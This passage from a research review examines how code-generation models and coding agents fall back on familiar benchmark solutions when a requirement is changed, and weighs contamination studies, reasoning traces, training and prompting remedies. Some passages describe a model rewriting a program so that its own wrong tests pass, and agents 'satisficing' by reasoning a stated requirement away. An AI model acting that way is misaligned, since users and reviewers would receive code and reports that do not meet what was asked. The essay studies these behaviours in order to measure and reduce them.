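However, all of their edits leave the old answer correct, so the method can detect a memory that depends on exact wording but not one that survives rewording. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder had the second kind. After 60 passes, it solved 94.2% of the originals and 92.5% of the reworded versions, and comparing those two scores would suggest that it had memorized almost nothing. But it solved only 42.9% of the altered versions, in which the requirement had changed.

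DyCodeEval's contaminated Llama models, by contrast, lost their new knowledge when the problem got a new story. A plausible reason is that a new story changes far more of the text than a paraphrase does.

Djiré and colleagues themselves raise a similar possibility. If a benchmark item appears many times in the training data, a model may learn to tolerate small changes to it without learning anything more general. They suggest this may have happened with Defects4J and CVEFixes. High sensitivity is also ambiguous, since a model may fail on a reworded task simply because it doesn't know enough about the subject.

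In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-4.1-mini, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-20B, to implement classic algorithms in seven programming languages. Every model had almost certainly seen these algorithms in training; one was Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths.

Maveli and colleagues compared the programs that different models wrote for the same problem and found that the text had little in common. The average similarity over 2,625 pairs was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no two programs were identical. But in a separate comparison of 2,215 pairs, 80% used the same approach. They conclude that models rebuild a known algorithm from memory rather than reproduce a stored text.

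The researchers' figures can't rule out copying, because they come from comparing the models' programs with each other and not with the training data. Two models that each copied a different web page would also have little text in common. The comparison includes wrong programs as well as correct ones, so it doesn't measure how much the correct answers overlap. The researchers accept that outputs alone can't fully distinguish recalling an algorithm from working it out.

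Their accuracy figures are more informative. The models produced a correct program only 41.2% of the time on average, although gpt-oss-20B reached 88.0%. For the same algorithm, accuracy could drop by more than ten points when the input described a network as a table of connections instead of a list. If models often fail on algorithms that appear in thousands of public projects, then having seen a solution does not mean a model can reproduce it on request. It is equally unsafe to infer from a failure that the model had not seen the solution.

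### What altered problems add to a search

A search of the training data can establish exposure, but it can't show whether the exposure affects what a model writes. Altered problems can show that the model falls back on old behaviour, but they leave its source open. Used together on the same problem, they narrow the possibilities:

| | The model reverts on the altered problem | The model solves the altered problem |
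|---|---|---|
| The search finds the original problem with its solution | Recall is likely, though habit could produce the same code | The exposure didn't prevent the model from adapting, and it may have been able to solve the original anyway |
| The search finds nothing | Habit is likely, unless the search missed a copy | Neither recall nor habit is causing a visible fault |

The comparison is more convincing over many problems. Riddell and colleagues didn't alter the problems they searched for, but the Stack and StarCoderBase are both public, so someone else could. They could make the same kinds of change to the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions turned up in the Stack and to the 396 others, keep those that StarCoderBase solves in their original form, and count reversions in each group. If the two rates were similar, habit would be enough to explain them. A much higher rate among the 104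 would suggest recall, provided the groups were otherwise similar. They may not be, because solutions that turn up in the Stack may also follow more common patterns, which would encourage reversion by habit as well.

When a model's training data is secret, dates can partly replace a search of that data. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* uses the training cutoffs of GPT models, since a model can't have trained on a problem that nobody had published yet. With altered problems, researchers could compare how often a model returns to the familiar solution on problems from before and after its cutoff. Newly written problems would also work if they invited the same habit. For example, researchers might pair the lowercase vowel counter with an unpublished task to count only the lowercase consonants in a surname. A model that counts capitals equally often in both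 tasks probably isn't relying on HumanEval.

Oddities in the old solution can provide further evidence. For example, MBPP's reference solution for counting positive numbers also counts zero. A correct program for that task is almost no evidence of exposure, because any competent programmer would write something similar. Repeating the mistake is stronger evidence, though programmers also make it independently. If a model reproduced several unrelated mistakes from the same benchmark, they would be very hard to explain as common programming habits.

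Most reversions on HumanEval and MBPP lack that kind of detail. The old solutions are short and conventional, so a model could revert to them after reading the exact problem, dozens of similar ones, or both. A reversion is therefore usually good evidence that the model has learned a pattern strongly enough to override an instruction, but weak evidence that it learned the pattern from the benchmark.

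## Do reasoning models and extra computation revert less?

A model might avoid reverting to a familiar pattern by working through the request before it writes any code. Developers train reasoning models to do this by writing out their working at length, in what is called a trace, before they answer. In the trace for a programming task, the model often restates the requirements, proposes a method and tries it by hand on an example.

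The model writes its program as a continuation of its reasoning trace. If the trace for the lowercase vowel counter contains the line "capitals don't count, so ACEDY gives 0", the model is much less likely to write the old function, and reasoning should reduce reversion. A longer trace has more room for lines like that, but also for lines like "this is the usual vowel exercise, so the user probably wants both cases", which make the old function more likely than it was before.

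*ReverseMath* (2026) includes an example of a model returning to an old answer in this way. The original answer to a mathematics question was 20, and the altered question's answer is −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, objected that a number of feet can't be negative, and then claimed that 100 − |−1| equals 20. (It equals 99.)

### Altered mathematics problems and puzzles

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on 164 altered questions, none of which involves writing code. The set has 84 competition mathematics problems, from AIME and the MATH500 collection, and 80 puzzles.

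To create the math problems, GPT-4o-mini proposed five new conditions for each of 220 known problems. OpenAI's o4-mini then filtered out versions that contradicted themselves, had no solution or kept the old answer, and a person checked the rest. The puzzles are famous ones altered to make them trivial. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, for example, the pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows.

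The traces contained three kinds of misreading. Some models kept reinterpreting a plain condition until their reading no longer matched it (interpretation overload). Others decided that the condition was a typing or translation error (input distrust). One model treated the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In the third kind (partial instruction attention), models followed only some of the instructions, typically the last or most noticeable ones.

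Here are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per question. Qwen3, Claude and Gemini are single models with reasoning switched off and on, while the last two rows pair an ordinary model with a related reasoning model:

| Model | AIME, ordinary | AIME, reasoning | MATH500, ordinary | MATH500, reasoning | Puzzles, ordinary | Puzzles, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
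| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 23.3 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 45.6 | 39.7 | 47.0 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 45.8 | 42.5 | 40.9 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 38.4 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but many of the differences are small. Only 34 of the questions come from AIME, and the published margins on those questions are mostly six to eight points. Scores fell clearly for both Qwen3 models on all three sets and for Claude on the puzzles. Gemini's scores hardly changed on the puzzles or MATH500.

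Jang and colleagues also had a language model judge from the first 15 paragraphs of each response whether Qwen3-32B had recognized the new condition. On the puzzles, it had done so 96% of the time with reasoning and 84% without. But among the responses that recognized the condition, only 38% were correct with reasoning, compared with 74% without. So on the puzzles, reasoning helped the model notice the change but made it less likely to answer correctly once it had. On AIME, though, the judge found that the model recognized the condition less often with reasoning (77%) than without (91%).

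Forcing Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) raised its score on altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. This is good evidence that the later parts of the reasoning can do harm, but the altered problems may also have needed less work. A changed programming task is usually about as hard as the original, so a short limit would probably hurt scores more there.

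The researchers measured whether each paragraph of a trace was more similar to the old solution or the new one. Accuracy changed little until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the old solution, and then it dropped sharply. This is consistent with models returning to the familiar problem, but the researchers didn't count how many wrong answers were the original answers, which would be stronger evidence than similar text.

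In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), longer reasoning lowered accuracy on some tasks designed to cause such a drop, but models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

Newer models can also differ a lot from one another. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models questions that look like riddles but contain no trick. Accuracy ranged from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini usually took the questions literally, while each of the other eight looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

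### Inverted problems, with and without code

Duchnowski and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on their textbook optimisation problems and the inverted versions. The models either worked out the answers themselves or wrote code for the Gurobi solver, and only the second condition tests code. The table gives accuracy on the textbook version followed by accuracy on the inverted version, as percentages of 150 random instances:

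| Model and condition | Graph colouring | Knapsack | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary, writes code | 12.0 → 10.0 | 45.3 → 34.0 | 13.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking, writes code | 76.0 → 75.3 | 86.7 → 81.3 | 56.0 → 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, writes code | 91.3 → 51.3 | 98.0 → 98.7 | 82.0 → 71.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary, answers step by step | 34.7 → 13.3 | 29.3 → 28.0 | 27.3 → 8.7 |
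| Qwen3-32B, thinking, answers itself | 77.3 → 34.7 | 28.7 → 28.0 | 14.7 → 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, answers itself | 100.0 → 38.0 | 62.7 → 67.3 | 34.7 → 28.0 |

The researchers conclude that the reasoning models, unlike the ordinary models, show no systematic loss on the changed versions, but that their accuracy still varies a great deal with how the problem is presented. This describes the table fairly as a whole but omits R1's losses on graph colouring. Those losses were larger on the harder instances, where R1's accuracy fell from 94% to 38% when writing code and from 98% to 23% when answering directly.

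The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from Qwen3-32B, because the same model was tested with and without thinking. When it wrote code, thinking raised its textbook scores by 41 to 64 points and left almost no loss from the inversion. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to following the rule, since Qwen may have written more code that crashed when it wasn't thinking. This can't be checked in the appendix, because the detailed table for Qwen without thinking repeats the numbers for Llama.

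R1's failures on inverted graph colouring, where no two unconnected nodes may share a colour, look much more like reversion. When R1 wrote code, its answers broke the rule in 0.7% of the textbook instances and 44.7% of the inverted ones.

Difficulty is an unlikely cause, because R1's code solved between 95% and 99% of the inverted instances told as stories. In one story, a teacher must form groups in which all the students are friends, which is the same task on the same networks. R1 could therefore handle the inverted rule when the text didn't resemble a textbook problem.

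But the textbook wording is also less clear. "Unconnected" can mean that no direct link joins two nodes, as the researchers intended, or that no path joins them. A model using the second meaning could give a whole connected network one colour, which breaks the intended rule. The wording about friends doesn't have this ambiguity. Duchnowski and colleagues counted textbook answers only for GPT-4o and Llama, so it's unknown how many of R1's wrong colourings follow the old rule.

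Qwen's fall when it answered graph colouring problems itself has a different explanation. It probably reached its output limit, which the researchers had set at about 4,100 tokens, before it could finish. None of its answers to the inverted version broke the rule, but in 65.3% of cases it gave no readable answer, compared with 21.3% on the textbook version. R1, with a limit of about 10,200 tokens, had the same trouble on other problems. Of 100 failed R1 traces the researchers read from this condition, 93 had reached the limit.

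Recognising the familiar problem didn't necessarily cause a failure. R1 mentioned graph colouring or a closely related term in every inverted instance, and it often wrote in its traces that the task was not the textbook one. When thinking Qwen wrote code, it mentioned such a term in 98% of the inverted instances, yet lost less than one point.

Accuracy could also vary widely under the ordinary rules. When R1 wrote code for the travelling salesman problem, it solved 82.0% of the textbook instances and 92.7%, 86.7% and 50.0% of the instances in the three stories. In the worst story, every failure was either code that crashed or an answer that the researchers' program couldn't read. Reversion can't explain those failures, because the stories kept the textbook goal.

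### Reasoning models on altered contest problems

In *UniCode*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of model, including o4-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on programming contest problems they had altered. Some changes only retell the problem or combine it with another. Others change a rule, such as asking for the longest non-decreasing sequence in a list instead of the longest increasing one, which changes the answer for [5, 5, 6] from 2 to 3. Still others make the input so large that a simple method becomes too slow.

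Scores fell by 31.2% on average when researchers altered LiveCodeBench problems that models had done well on. Reasoning models' scores fell too. The largest drop for o4-mini was 37%, on the problems with larger inputs.

On the full set of 492 altered problems, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 60.5% with thinking and 49.8% without, so a programmer with an altered problem would do better to leave thinking on. But thinking also makes the model better at programming in general, and without matching scores for the original problems, we can't tell whether it reduced reversion.

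Zheng and colleagues report that models often return to the logic of the source problem, which they call "seed-problem regression". They illustrate it with two cases but give no rate, and neither case is a clear reversion:

- One source problem asks for the group of numbers with the largest product, chosen from at most 13. The altered problem asks for a group of exactly K numbers, chosen from up to 200. Programs by Qwen-Flash and Llama tried every group of K numbers, which could mean about 9 × 10⁵⁸ groups. These programs did adopt the new rule about K. They kept an exhaustive search that would have been fast enough before, but a programmer who had never seen the source might try that too.
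- Another problem asks whether removing k numbers can leave a list that rearranges into a palindrome in which odd and even numbers alternate. Programs by GPT-4o and Gemini only counted the odd and even numbers. They ignored the palindrome, which is the main requirement of one of the source problems, so they hardly returned to it.

The researchers also had a language model sort the failures into types such as wrong algorithms, logic bugs and slow methods, but a reversion could belong to any of these.

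*CodeCrash* (2025), which tested how well models read code rather than write it, supports both predictions about reasoning. Its three reasoning models were the most robust of the 17 tested when the code's structure changed or misleading text appeared beside it. But plausible false hints could lead them into long, unproductive reasoning that ended in failure. When writing code, a capable reasoning model can still revert, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the programs that Roh and colleagues printed.

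### More attempts

A model can also use extra computation to make several attempts at the same problem instead of writing a longer trace. How much this helps depends on whether the attempts fail on the same problems. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 altered problems with one attempt each. If every attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that five attempts at a problem all fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the model instead always solves the same 70 problems and always reverts on the other 30, five attempts still solve only 70.

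Results from *RepoReasoner* (2026) are closer to the second case, although the task was to predict a program's output. An automatic rewrite changed the programs' inputs and outputs but kept their logic. GPT-4.1 mini scored 7.8 points lower on the rewritten versions with one attempt and 6.7 lower with five. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the gap was 8.8 points with one attempt and 8.1 with five. A version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had smaller gaps, 3.0 points with one attempt and 4.1 with five, but more attempts didn't close the gap for it either.

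Even when one of the attempts is right, it still has to be picked out. A common method is to run all the programs and choose the output that most of them agree on. Reversions are a particular problem for this method because they all give the same wrong output, while unrelated mistakes tend to give different outputs. If a model adapts in 40% of its attempts and reverts in the other 60%, a majority vote among 11 programs will choose the adapted version only about 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

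Zheng and colleagues used model-written programs to produce the expected outputs for their tests, so they had to deal with mistakes that the programs shared. Before taking a vote, they compared each program on small inputs with a slow but simple program that tries every possibility, and discarded those that disagreed. This catches mistakes in clever shortcuts, but it wouldn't catch a reversion if the simple program had also implemented the old requirement.

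### Running the code against tests

Running the program gives the model information that it can't get from more reasoning or a vote. But that information helps against reversion only if at least one test uses a discriminating input. The old vowel counter passes tests on "abcde" and "key", so running them would only make the model more confident in the wrong program. A test on "ACEDY" would expose the mistake, and the model could then correct the code.

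Such a test also makes repeated attempts much more useful. If a model adapts in half of its attempts, at least one of five attempts will be correct about 97% of the time, and the test can identify it.

The UniCode results suggest that ordinary random tests often miss the mistakes of strong models. Each problem had about 20 random tests, 20 designed to expose slow or fragile programs, and 10 small corner cases. GPT-5's score would have been 8.9 points higher without the corner cases, but only 2.3 points higher without the random tests. Random tests can miss reversions in the same way, though these mistakes weren't necessarily reversions.

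Tests can help even if the model can't run them. *Artificial or Just Artful?* found that putting a task's tests in the prompt consistently raised scores, though showing only some of them helped less. For an altered problem, a visible test would repeat the new requirement as a concrete example if its input has different correct outputs in the original and altered versions.

A model that writes its own tests may build the old requirement into them, as GPT-5.2 did in Haroon and colleagues' experiment. If a model wrote a test for the lowercase task that expected 3 for "ACEDY", a correct program would fail it, and the model might then turn the program into the original solution to make the test pass. The expected output needs to come from the person who made the change or someone who has read the new requirement carefully.

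### The missing comparison

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published count of how often current reasoning models return the original solution when they write code for altered problems. The closest studies measured something else or used a different kind of problem. Haroon and colleagues counted old behaviour in tests rather than programs. Song and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on altered contest problems but reported only how much their accuracy dropped. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on reworded LiveCodeBench problems, for which the original solution is still correct.

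Zhang and colleagues tested no reasoning models. The newest models in their comparison, two versions of Llama 4, lost 2% and 3% of their accuracy on altered MBPP+ problems but 39% and 40% on altered BigCodeBench problems. The altered BigCodeBench problems may therefore still be hard enough to be useful for testing stronger models.

A better experiment would use the controls described earlier and compare one model's outputs with reasoning switched off and on. Researchers would count reversions as a share of all attempts, since reversions could become a larger share of failures just because reasoning had removed other mistakes.

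The same experiment could separate the effects of different forms of extra computation. One group of runs would get one long trace, another would get several short attempts with the same total number of tokens, and a third would be able to run tests. In half of the third group's runs, the tests would include a discriminating input.

Researchers need more problems to compare the two modes when reversions are rare. If each mode used separate problems, they would need about 430 per mode for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reversions from 10% to 5%, and about 2,300 per mode for a fall from 2% to 1%. Using the same problems in both modes should reduce these numbers.

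The traces of the reverted attempts would help explain the result. If a trace never mentions the changed requirement, the model probably missed it, and a test or a reminder might be enough. If the model mentions the requirement in the trace but dismisses it as a mistake, it needs a way to ask the user. Some developers show users only a summary of the trace, so researchers outside those companies would have to start with open models.

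## Can training or prompting reduce reversion?

Developers could train a model differently or change its prompt instead of giving it more time to think. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B on BigCodeBench tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce each task's reference solution. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 if a program passed all tests and 0 otherwise.

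The two methods could affect reversion differently because SFT favours one particular program. If the model writes a correct vowel counter that uses a loop, SFT would still push it towards the published version. PPO would give both versions full reward, so the model could keep its own approach. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against their training. It attributes a similar habit to fine-tuning data that ties a type of problem to one method, though its examples are word problems rather than code.

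### Imitating solutions or passing tests

Zhang and colleagues trained on four-fifths of the tasks and tested on the rest, so neither method had shown the model the test tasks or their solutions. Accuracy on the original tasks rose from 25.88% to 27.63% with SFT and to 26.75% with PPO. The test set had about 228 tasks, and the published figures correspond to the following counts:

| | Before training | After SFT | After PPO |
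|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks solved | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Altered tasks solved | 37 | 35 | 39 |
| Relative accuracy drop | 37.3% | 44.4% | 36.0% |
| Similarity to original solutions | 0.192 | 0.409 | 0.222 |
| HMI (similarity × relative drop) | 0.072 | 0.182 | 0.080 |

After SFT, the index was two and a half times as high, but the model solved only two fewer altered tasks. Most of the increase came from higher similarity. If similarity had stayed at 0.192, the index would have risen only to 0.085.

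The extra similarity likely comes from style. After training on about 900 reference solutions from one benchmark, a model will probably lay out its functions as those solutions do. It can't have memorized the test tasks' solutions during SFT, because they weren't in the training set. The altered reference solutions have nearly the same style as the originals, since GPT-5 changed only one element of each. The model's code may therefore also have moved closer to the altered solutions, which HMI doesn't measure.

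PPO may also look better partly because it changed the model less. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a tenth to a fifth of SFT's. Learning rates aren't directly comparable across methods, but PPO's smaller gain on the original tasks fits this explanation. A fairer comparison would stop both methods at the same accuracy on the original tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast between SFT and PPO in the Qwen-2.5 models they tested. They warn against concluding that PPO is better in general, and their caution is justified because the differences on Llama were only two to six tasks.

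Stopping SFT early isn't a complete remedy either. In the 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues used an older memorization score, the sum of the average accuracy loss on three edited versions of each task and any excess similarity to the old solution. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this score rose from 0.100 to 0.200 in the first ten passes over the training problems, before the model began to overfit. It reached 0.544 after 50 passes, then levelled off.

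### Training on the altered problems

Chen and colleagues also tried four remedies on the same model. Two used SFT, one on altered problems alone and the other on an equal mix of original and altered problems. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Chen and colleagues marked the new solution as preferred over the old one. The fourth remedy, problem translation, changes the prompt instead of the model.

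| Remedy | Originals solved | Altered solved | Similarity to old solution | Similarity to new solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 44.2% | 0.157 | 0.230 |
| SFT on altered problems | 68.6% | 43.8% | 0.397 | 0.301 |
| SFT on an equal mix | 54.4% | 40.3% | 0.499 | 0.234 |
| DPO | 46.5% | 48.2% | 0.101 | 0.159 |
| Problem translation | 44.7% | 43.8% | 0.180 | 0.277 |

The first SFT result is strange because the model trained on the altered problems but then solved one fewer of them than before and 16 more of the originals. Its code also became more like the old solutions. Ordinary training on the originals produced similar results somewhere between 10 and 20 passes, so the data or labels may have been mixed up.

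The row for the equal mix also has problems. Both of its similarity figures are identical to those from ordinary training after 20 passes, which may be a copying error. According to the text, accuracy on the originals rose with either set of training data, but in the table it fell by seven points for the mix. These two rows are therefore weak evidence that training on altered problems doesn't work.

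DPO was the only remedy that raised the score on altered problems. Out of 226 problems, the model solved nine more altered versions but 34 fewer originals. Even that gain may be overstated, because the preferred answers used in training came from the same altered problems used in the test. The model may have learned some of those answers instead of learning to notice a changed requirement.

The loss on the originals isn't surprising, because the old solution is the right answer to the original problem. If training marks it as worse without showing that this depends on the task text, the model learns to avoid it everywhere. The old and new solutions also share most of their code, so discouraging one can discourage much of the other. After DPO, the model's code was less similar to both solutions.

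A better set of pairs would include both versions of each task, with the old solution preferred for the original text and rejected for the altered text. *SemOPT* (2026) uses a related design for optimisation problems, training a separate model to score whether a program matches a given problem. The training pairs contrast correct programs with faulty ones that still run and return a number. Many of the faulty programs are correct programs with a single change. For altered programming tasks, the original solution would be a natural choice for the faulty program. *SemOPT* wasn't designed to measure reversion, so this use remains untested.

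### Comparing the draft with the request

Problem translation targets reversion more directly. The model first writes a draft program, and GPT-4o then describes what the draft does. The model compares this description with the task and writes a final program. If the draft for the lowercase task were the old vowel counter, GPT-4o should describe it as counting both uppercase and lowercase vowels, and the mismatch with the task would be easy to see.

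Problem translation did correct the model's program for the altered rectangle problem, and so did DPO.

Over the whole set, though, the model solved one fewer altered problem and 38 fewer originals with problem translation. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because the model looks for a difference even when there isn't one, and because GPT-4o sometimes describes the draft incorrectly. Both would do the most damage when the first draft was already right. Keeping the draft unless the comparison finds a specific conflict might avoid some of this, but they didn't test it.

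They count both DPO and problem translation as reducing memorization, because the older score fell from 0.100 to 0.022 with DPO and to 0.016 with problem translation. But that score depends on the gap in performance between the original and edited problems, so a model can lower it by getting worse at the originals. Problem translation narrowed the gap only by making the model worse at the originals.

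### Hints and instructions

A much easier remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Duchnowski and colleagues told the models that the user thought the task resembled a particular textbook problem, such as the knapsack problem. They did this to test whether models did badly on the stories and inverted versions because they hadn't recognised the underlying problem.

The hint raised accuracy in a handful of conditions, but in most of those, models still did better on the textbook version. In one of the better cases, which used a worked example and step-by-step reasoning, models solved the knapsack variants more accurately than the textbook version. Some of that advantage may not come from the hint, because even without it, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher on the inverted version than on the textbook version in the harder set of knapsack instances.

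This hint could even be harmful on an inverted task. It names the familiar problem without saying which rule has changed, so it might strengthen the association that causes reversion. It is therefore a poor substitute for a warning such as "this differs from the usual vowel exercise, because capitals do not count".

Worked examples give the model more information than a hint, but their effect was also uneven. These are GPT-4o's scores on 150 random inverted instances of each problem when it reasoned step by step:

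| Inverted problem | Without a worked example | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Knapsack | 50.7% | 45.3% |
| Travelling salesman | 17.3% | 28.0% |

The example, itself an inverted problem, may have helped with the travelling salesman problem, although GPT-4o's score on the textbook version also rose by six points. The example didn't help with graph colouring, where GPT-4o most often fell back on the textbook rule.

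A test of warnings would have to include unchanged tasks with the same warning. Otherwise, a warning that makes a model treat every familiar problem as possibly altered would look like a success. The loss on unchanged tasks can be large. In problem translation, looking for differences came with a drop of 17 percentage points on the original problems.

*AlgoSkill* (2026) tests a system that chooses a sequence of algorithm-design skills for the model to apply. This method solved 67.8% of 270 altered problems, compared with 60.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 58.9% for answering directly. It solved 24 more problems than answering directly did, and step-by-step reasoning solved three more.

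But better general programming ability could produce the same gain, and the comparison doesn't separate reversions from other failures. A third of the altered problems change only the size or range of the inputs, which can leave the old solution correct. Claude Haiku-4 wrote the altered texts, reference solutions and test inputs, so its mistakes could end up in the expected outputs, as GPT-4's could in EvoEval.

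### Training data without the familiar cues

Another approach is to remove the features that make a training problem look familiar. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) noticed in *The Imitation Game* that models often respond to the format of a programming contest problem by writing a remembered code template, even when the task is to work out the answer for one input. To prevent this, they extract the mathematical core of a Codeforces problem and retell it in an everyday setting. They then run a correct program on the chosen input, record its intermediate values, and have a language model turn these into a written explanation for training.

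Before any training, they tested how a Qwen3 model responded to different versions of the problems. (The text names the 32-billion-parameter model, but the table's caption names the 8-billion one.)

| Version of the problem | Answers in which the model tried to write code | Overall accuracy | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest text | 38.7% | 23.8% | 27.2% |
| Contest story removed | 29.9% | 34.4% | 36.0% |
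| Retold in an everyday setting | 0.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

Retelling the problems almost eliminated the attempts to write code, which supports the idea that the format triggers them. But the drop in these attempts explains only part of the gain in accuracy. With the contest text, even the answers without code were right only 27.2% of the time, 15 points lower than after the retelling. The new wording probably made the problems easier to follow as well.

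Training on the retold problems also worked better than training on the contest texts, especially with SFT. Qwen3-4B's average on general reasoning tests fell from 58.9 to 45.1 after SFT on the contest problems but rose to 61.6 after SFT on the retold ones. Reinforcement learning on the contest problems lowered the average only to 56.5, and on the retold ones raised it to 62.7. As in the Llama experiment, reinforcement learning on familiar-looking tasks disturbed the model less than SFT did.

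None of this shows that the trained models revert less, because Zhang, Liao and colleagues didn't test altered problems. Their coding tests were familiar ones, including HumanEval and MBPP. A programmer's request will also usually contain the cues that their method removes. Someone who wants an unusual vowel counter will still ask for a vowel counter, so the model has to learn not to follow the familiar pattern even when those cues are present.

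### Small models and current systems

Most of the models in these training experiments had between four and eight billion parameters, and the strongest evidence on altered code comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. The leading models of October 2026 are far more capable and are trained on much more varied data, so the effect sizes are unlikely to carry over to them. For example, the loss of 34 of 139 solved originals after DPO reflects the use of a small model and badly matched pairs more than it reflects preference training in general.

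The difference between imitation and reward is more likely to carry over, because it follows from what each method trains the model to do. Even so, Llama's net loss on altered tasks was 22 both before and after PPO on ordinary tasks. Rewarding correct programs may avoid strengthening an old pattern but still not teach the model to abandon it. Teaching that would probably require training on altered tasks whose tests reject the old solution.

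Producing such tasks automatically is risky because a rewrite can change a rule by mistake. *AR²* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning on machine-rewritten problems, gives two examples. In the original problem, a word is valid for a puzzle if it contains the puzzle's first letter and uses only letters from the puzzle, so "face" is valid for "abcdefg". One rewrite requires the word to contain *all* the puzzle's letters, and the other requires it to start with the puzzle's first letter, so both make "face" invalid.

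Some of the altered problems in *Chain-of-Code Collapse* kept their old tests. Reinforcement learning on such problems would reward the original solution and so teach the model to revert. A larger model wouldn't be protected from this, and might learn to revert faster.

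## How far can coding agents be trusted with an unusual requirement?

The training experiments all used self-contained tasks, but many programmers now give their requests to coding agents. An agent receives a request and a repository (all the files of a project). It decides which files to read and change, runs commands, and returns a patch (a list of lines to add and remove).

A coding agent with no published solution to recall may still follow a general convention, such as returning a default when a value is missing, or copy how the rest of the repository handles similar cases.

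*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) separates the influence of an agent's general habits from that of nearby code, using tasks with two valid implementations. In 5,625 trials, four agents shared the same preferences when the repository held no example. When existing code used the implementation they did not prefer, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. Nearby code can therefore easily override a general habit, at least when both implementations work.

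In a smaller comparison, two agents got instructions that conflicted with the existing code. They succeeded in 59 of 60 trials when a written rule stated what took priority, and in 38 of 60 when they had only code examples to go by.

### The same task with one requirement changed

A paired test can show whether an agent acts on an unusual requirement:

1. Write two requests that differ in one requirement. One follows the usual convention and the other departs from it.
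2. Before running anything, write down which inputs should give different results and which part of the patch should differ.
3. Give each request to the agent several times, always in a new session with a fresh copy of the repository.
4. Run the same tests on every patch, then compare the patches.

Suppose a project needs a function that looks up secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The ordinary request is to return the secret, or a default if it is missing. The altered request adds a sentence: "If a missing secret's name starts with `prod_`, raise `SecretNotFoundError`, even if the caller supplied a default." The team might want this because a live system should stop rather than run with a placeholder password. A correct program for the altered request is:

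```python
def get_secret(secrets, name, default=None):
    if name.startswith("prod_") and name not in secrets:
        raise SecretNotFoundError(name)
    return secrets.get(name, default)
```

The ordinary version has only the first and last lines. The patches should therefore differ by the two lines in the middle and, if the project doesn't have this error yet, by its definition. With no secrets stored, the possible programs behave as follows:

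| Program written for the altered request | `prod_key`, no default | `prod_key`, default "x" | `test_key`, default "x" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | error | error | "x" |
| Reversion to the convention | None | "x" | "x" |
| Partial adaptation: a supplied default prevents the error | error | "x" | "x" |
| Overcorrection: every missing secret raises the error | error | error | error |

The partial adaptation is an easy mistake to make because Python's own `getattr` also raises an error for a missing attribute only when the caller supplies no default. A test that omits the default would miss the mistake.

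Patches for the same request also differ, so an unexpected difference between two patches may have nothing to do with the changed requirement. A researcher should therefore first compare several patches for the ordinary request. Some of the variation is unnecessary code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful sessions by 18 models in GitHub's command-line agent. On SWE-bench Verified, which includes problems that leading models had seen in training, about 11% of the code units in an average patch were unnecessary, and 89% of those units changed the program's behaviour.

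A patch can also contain the expected lines and have no effect. If another function catches `SecretNotFoundError` and substitutes an empty password, the live system will behave as it did before. Evaluators have to use tests to determine whether the agent met the requirement, and comparing the patches then helps them locate the fault.

### When an agent reasons its way out of a requirement

An agent can notice a requirement, plan a correct solution and still write something else. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing. By their definition, the agent considers a choice that meets the requirement but commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. They distinguish four kinds of reason:

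- The agent decides that the requirement can mean something else.
- It assumes that some of the cases covered by the requirement won't arise.
- It settles for a weaker version.
- It sees a conflict with another requirement and gives that one priority.

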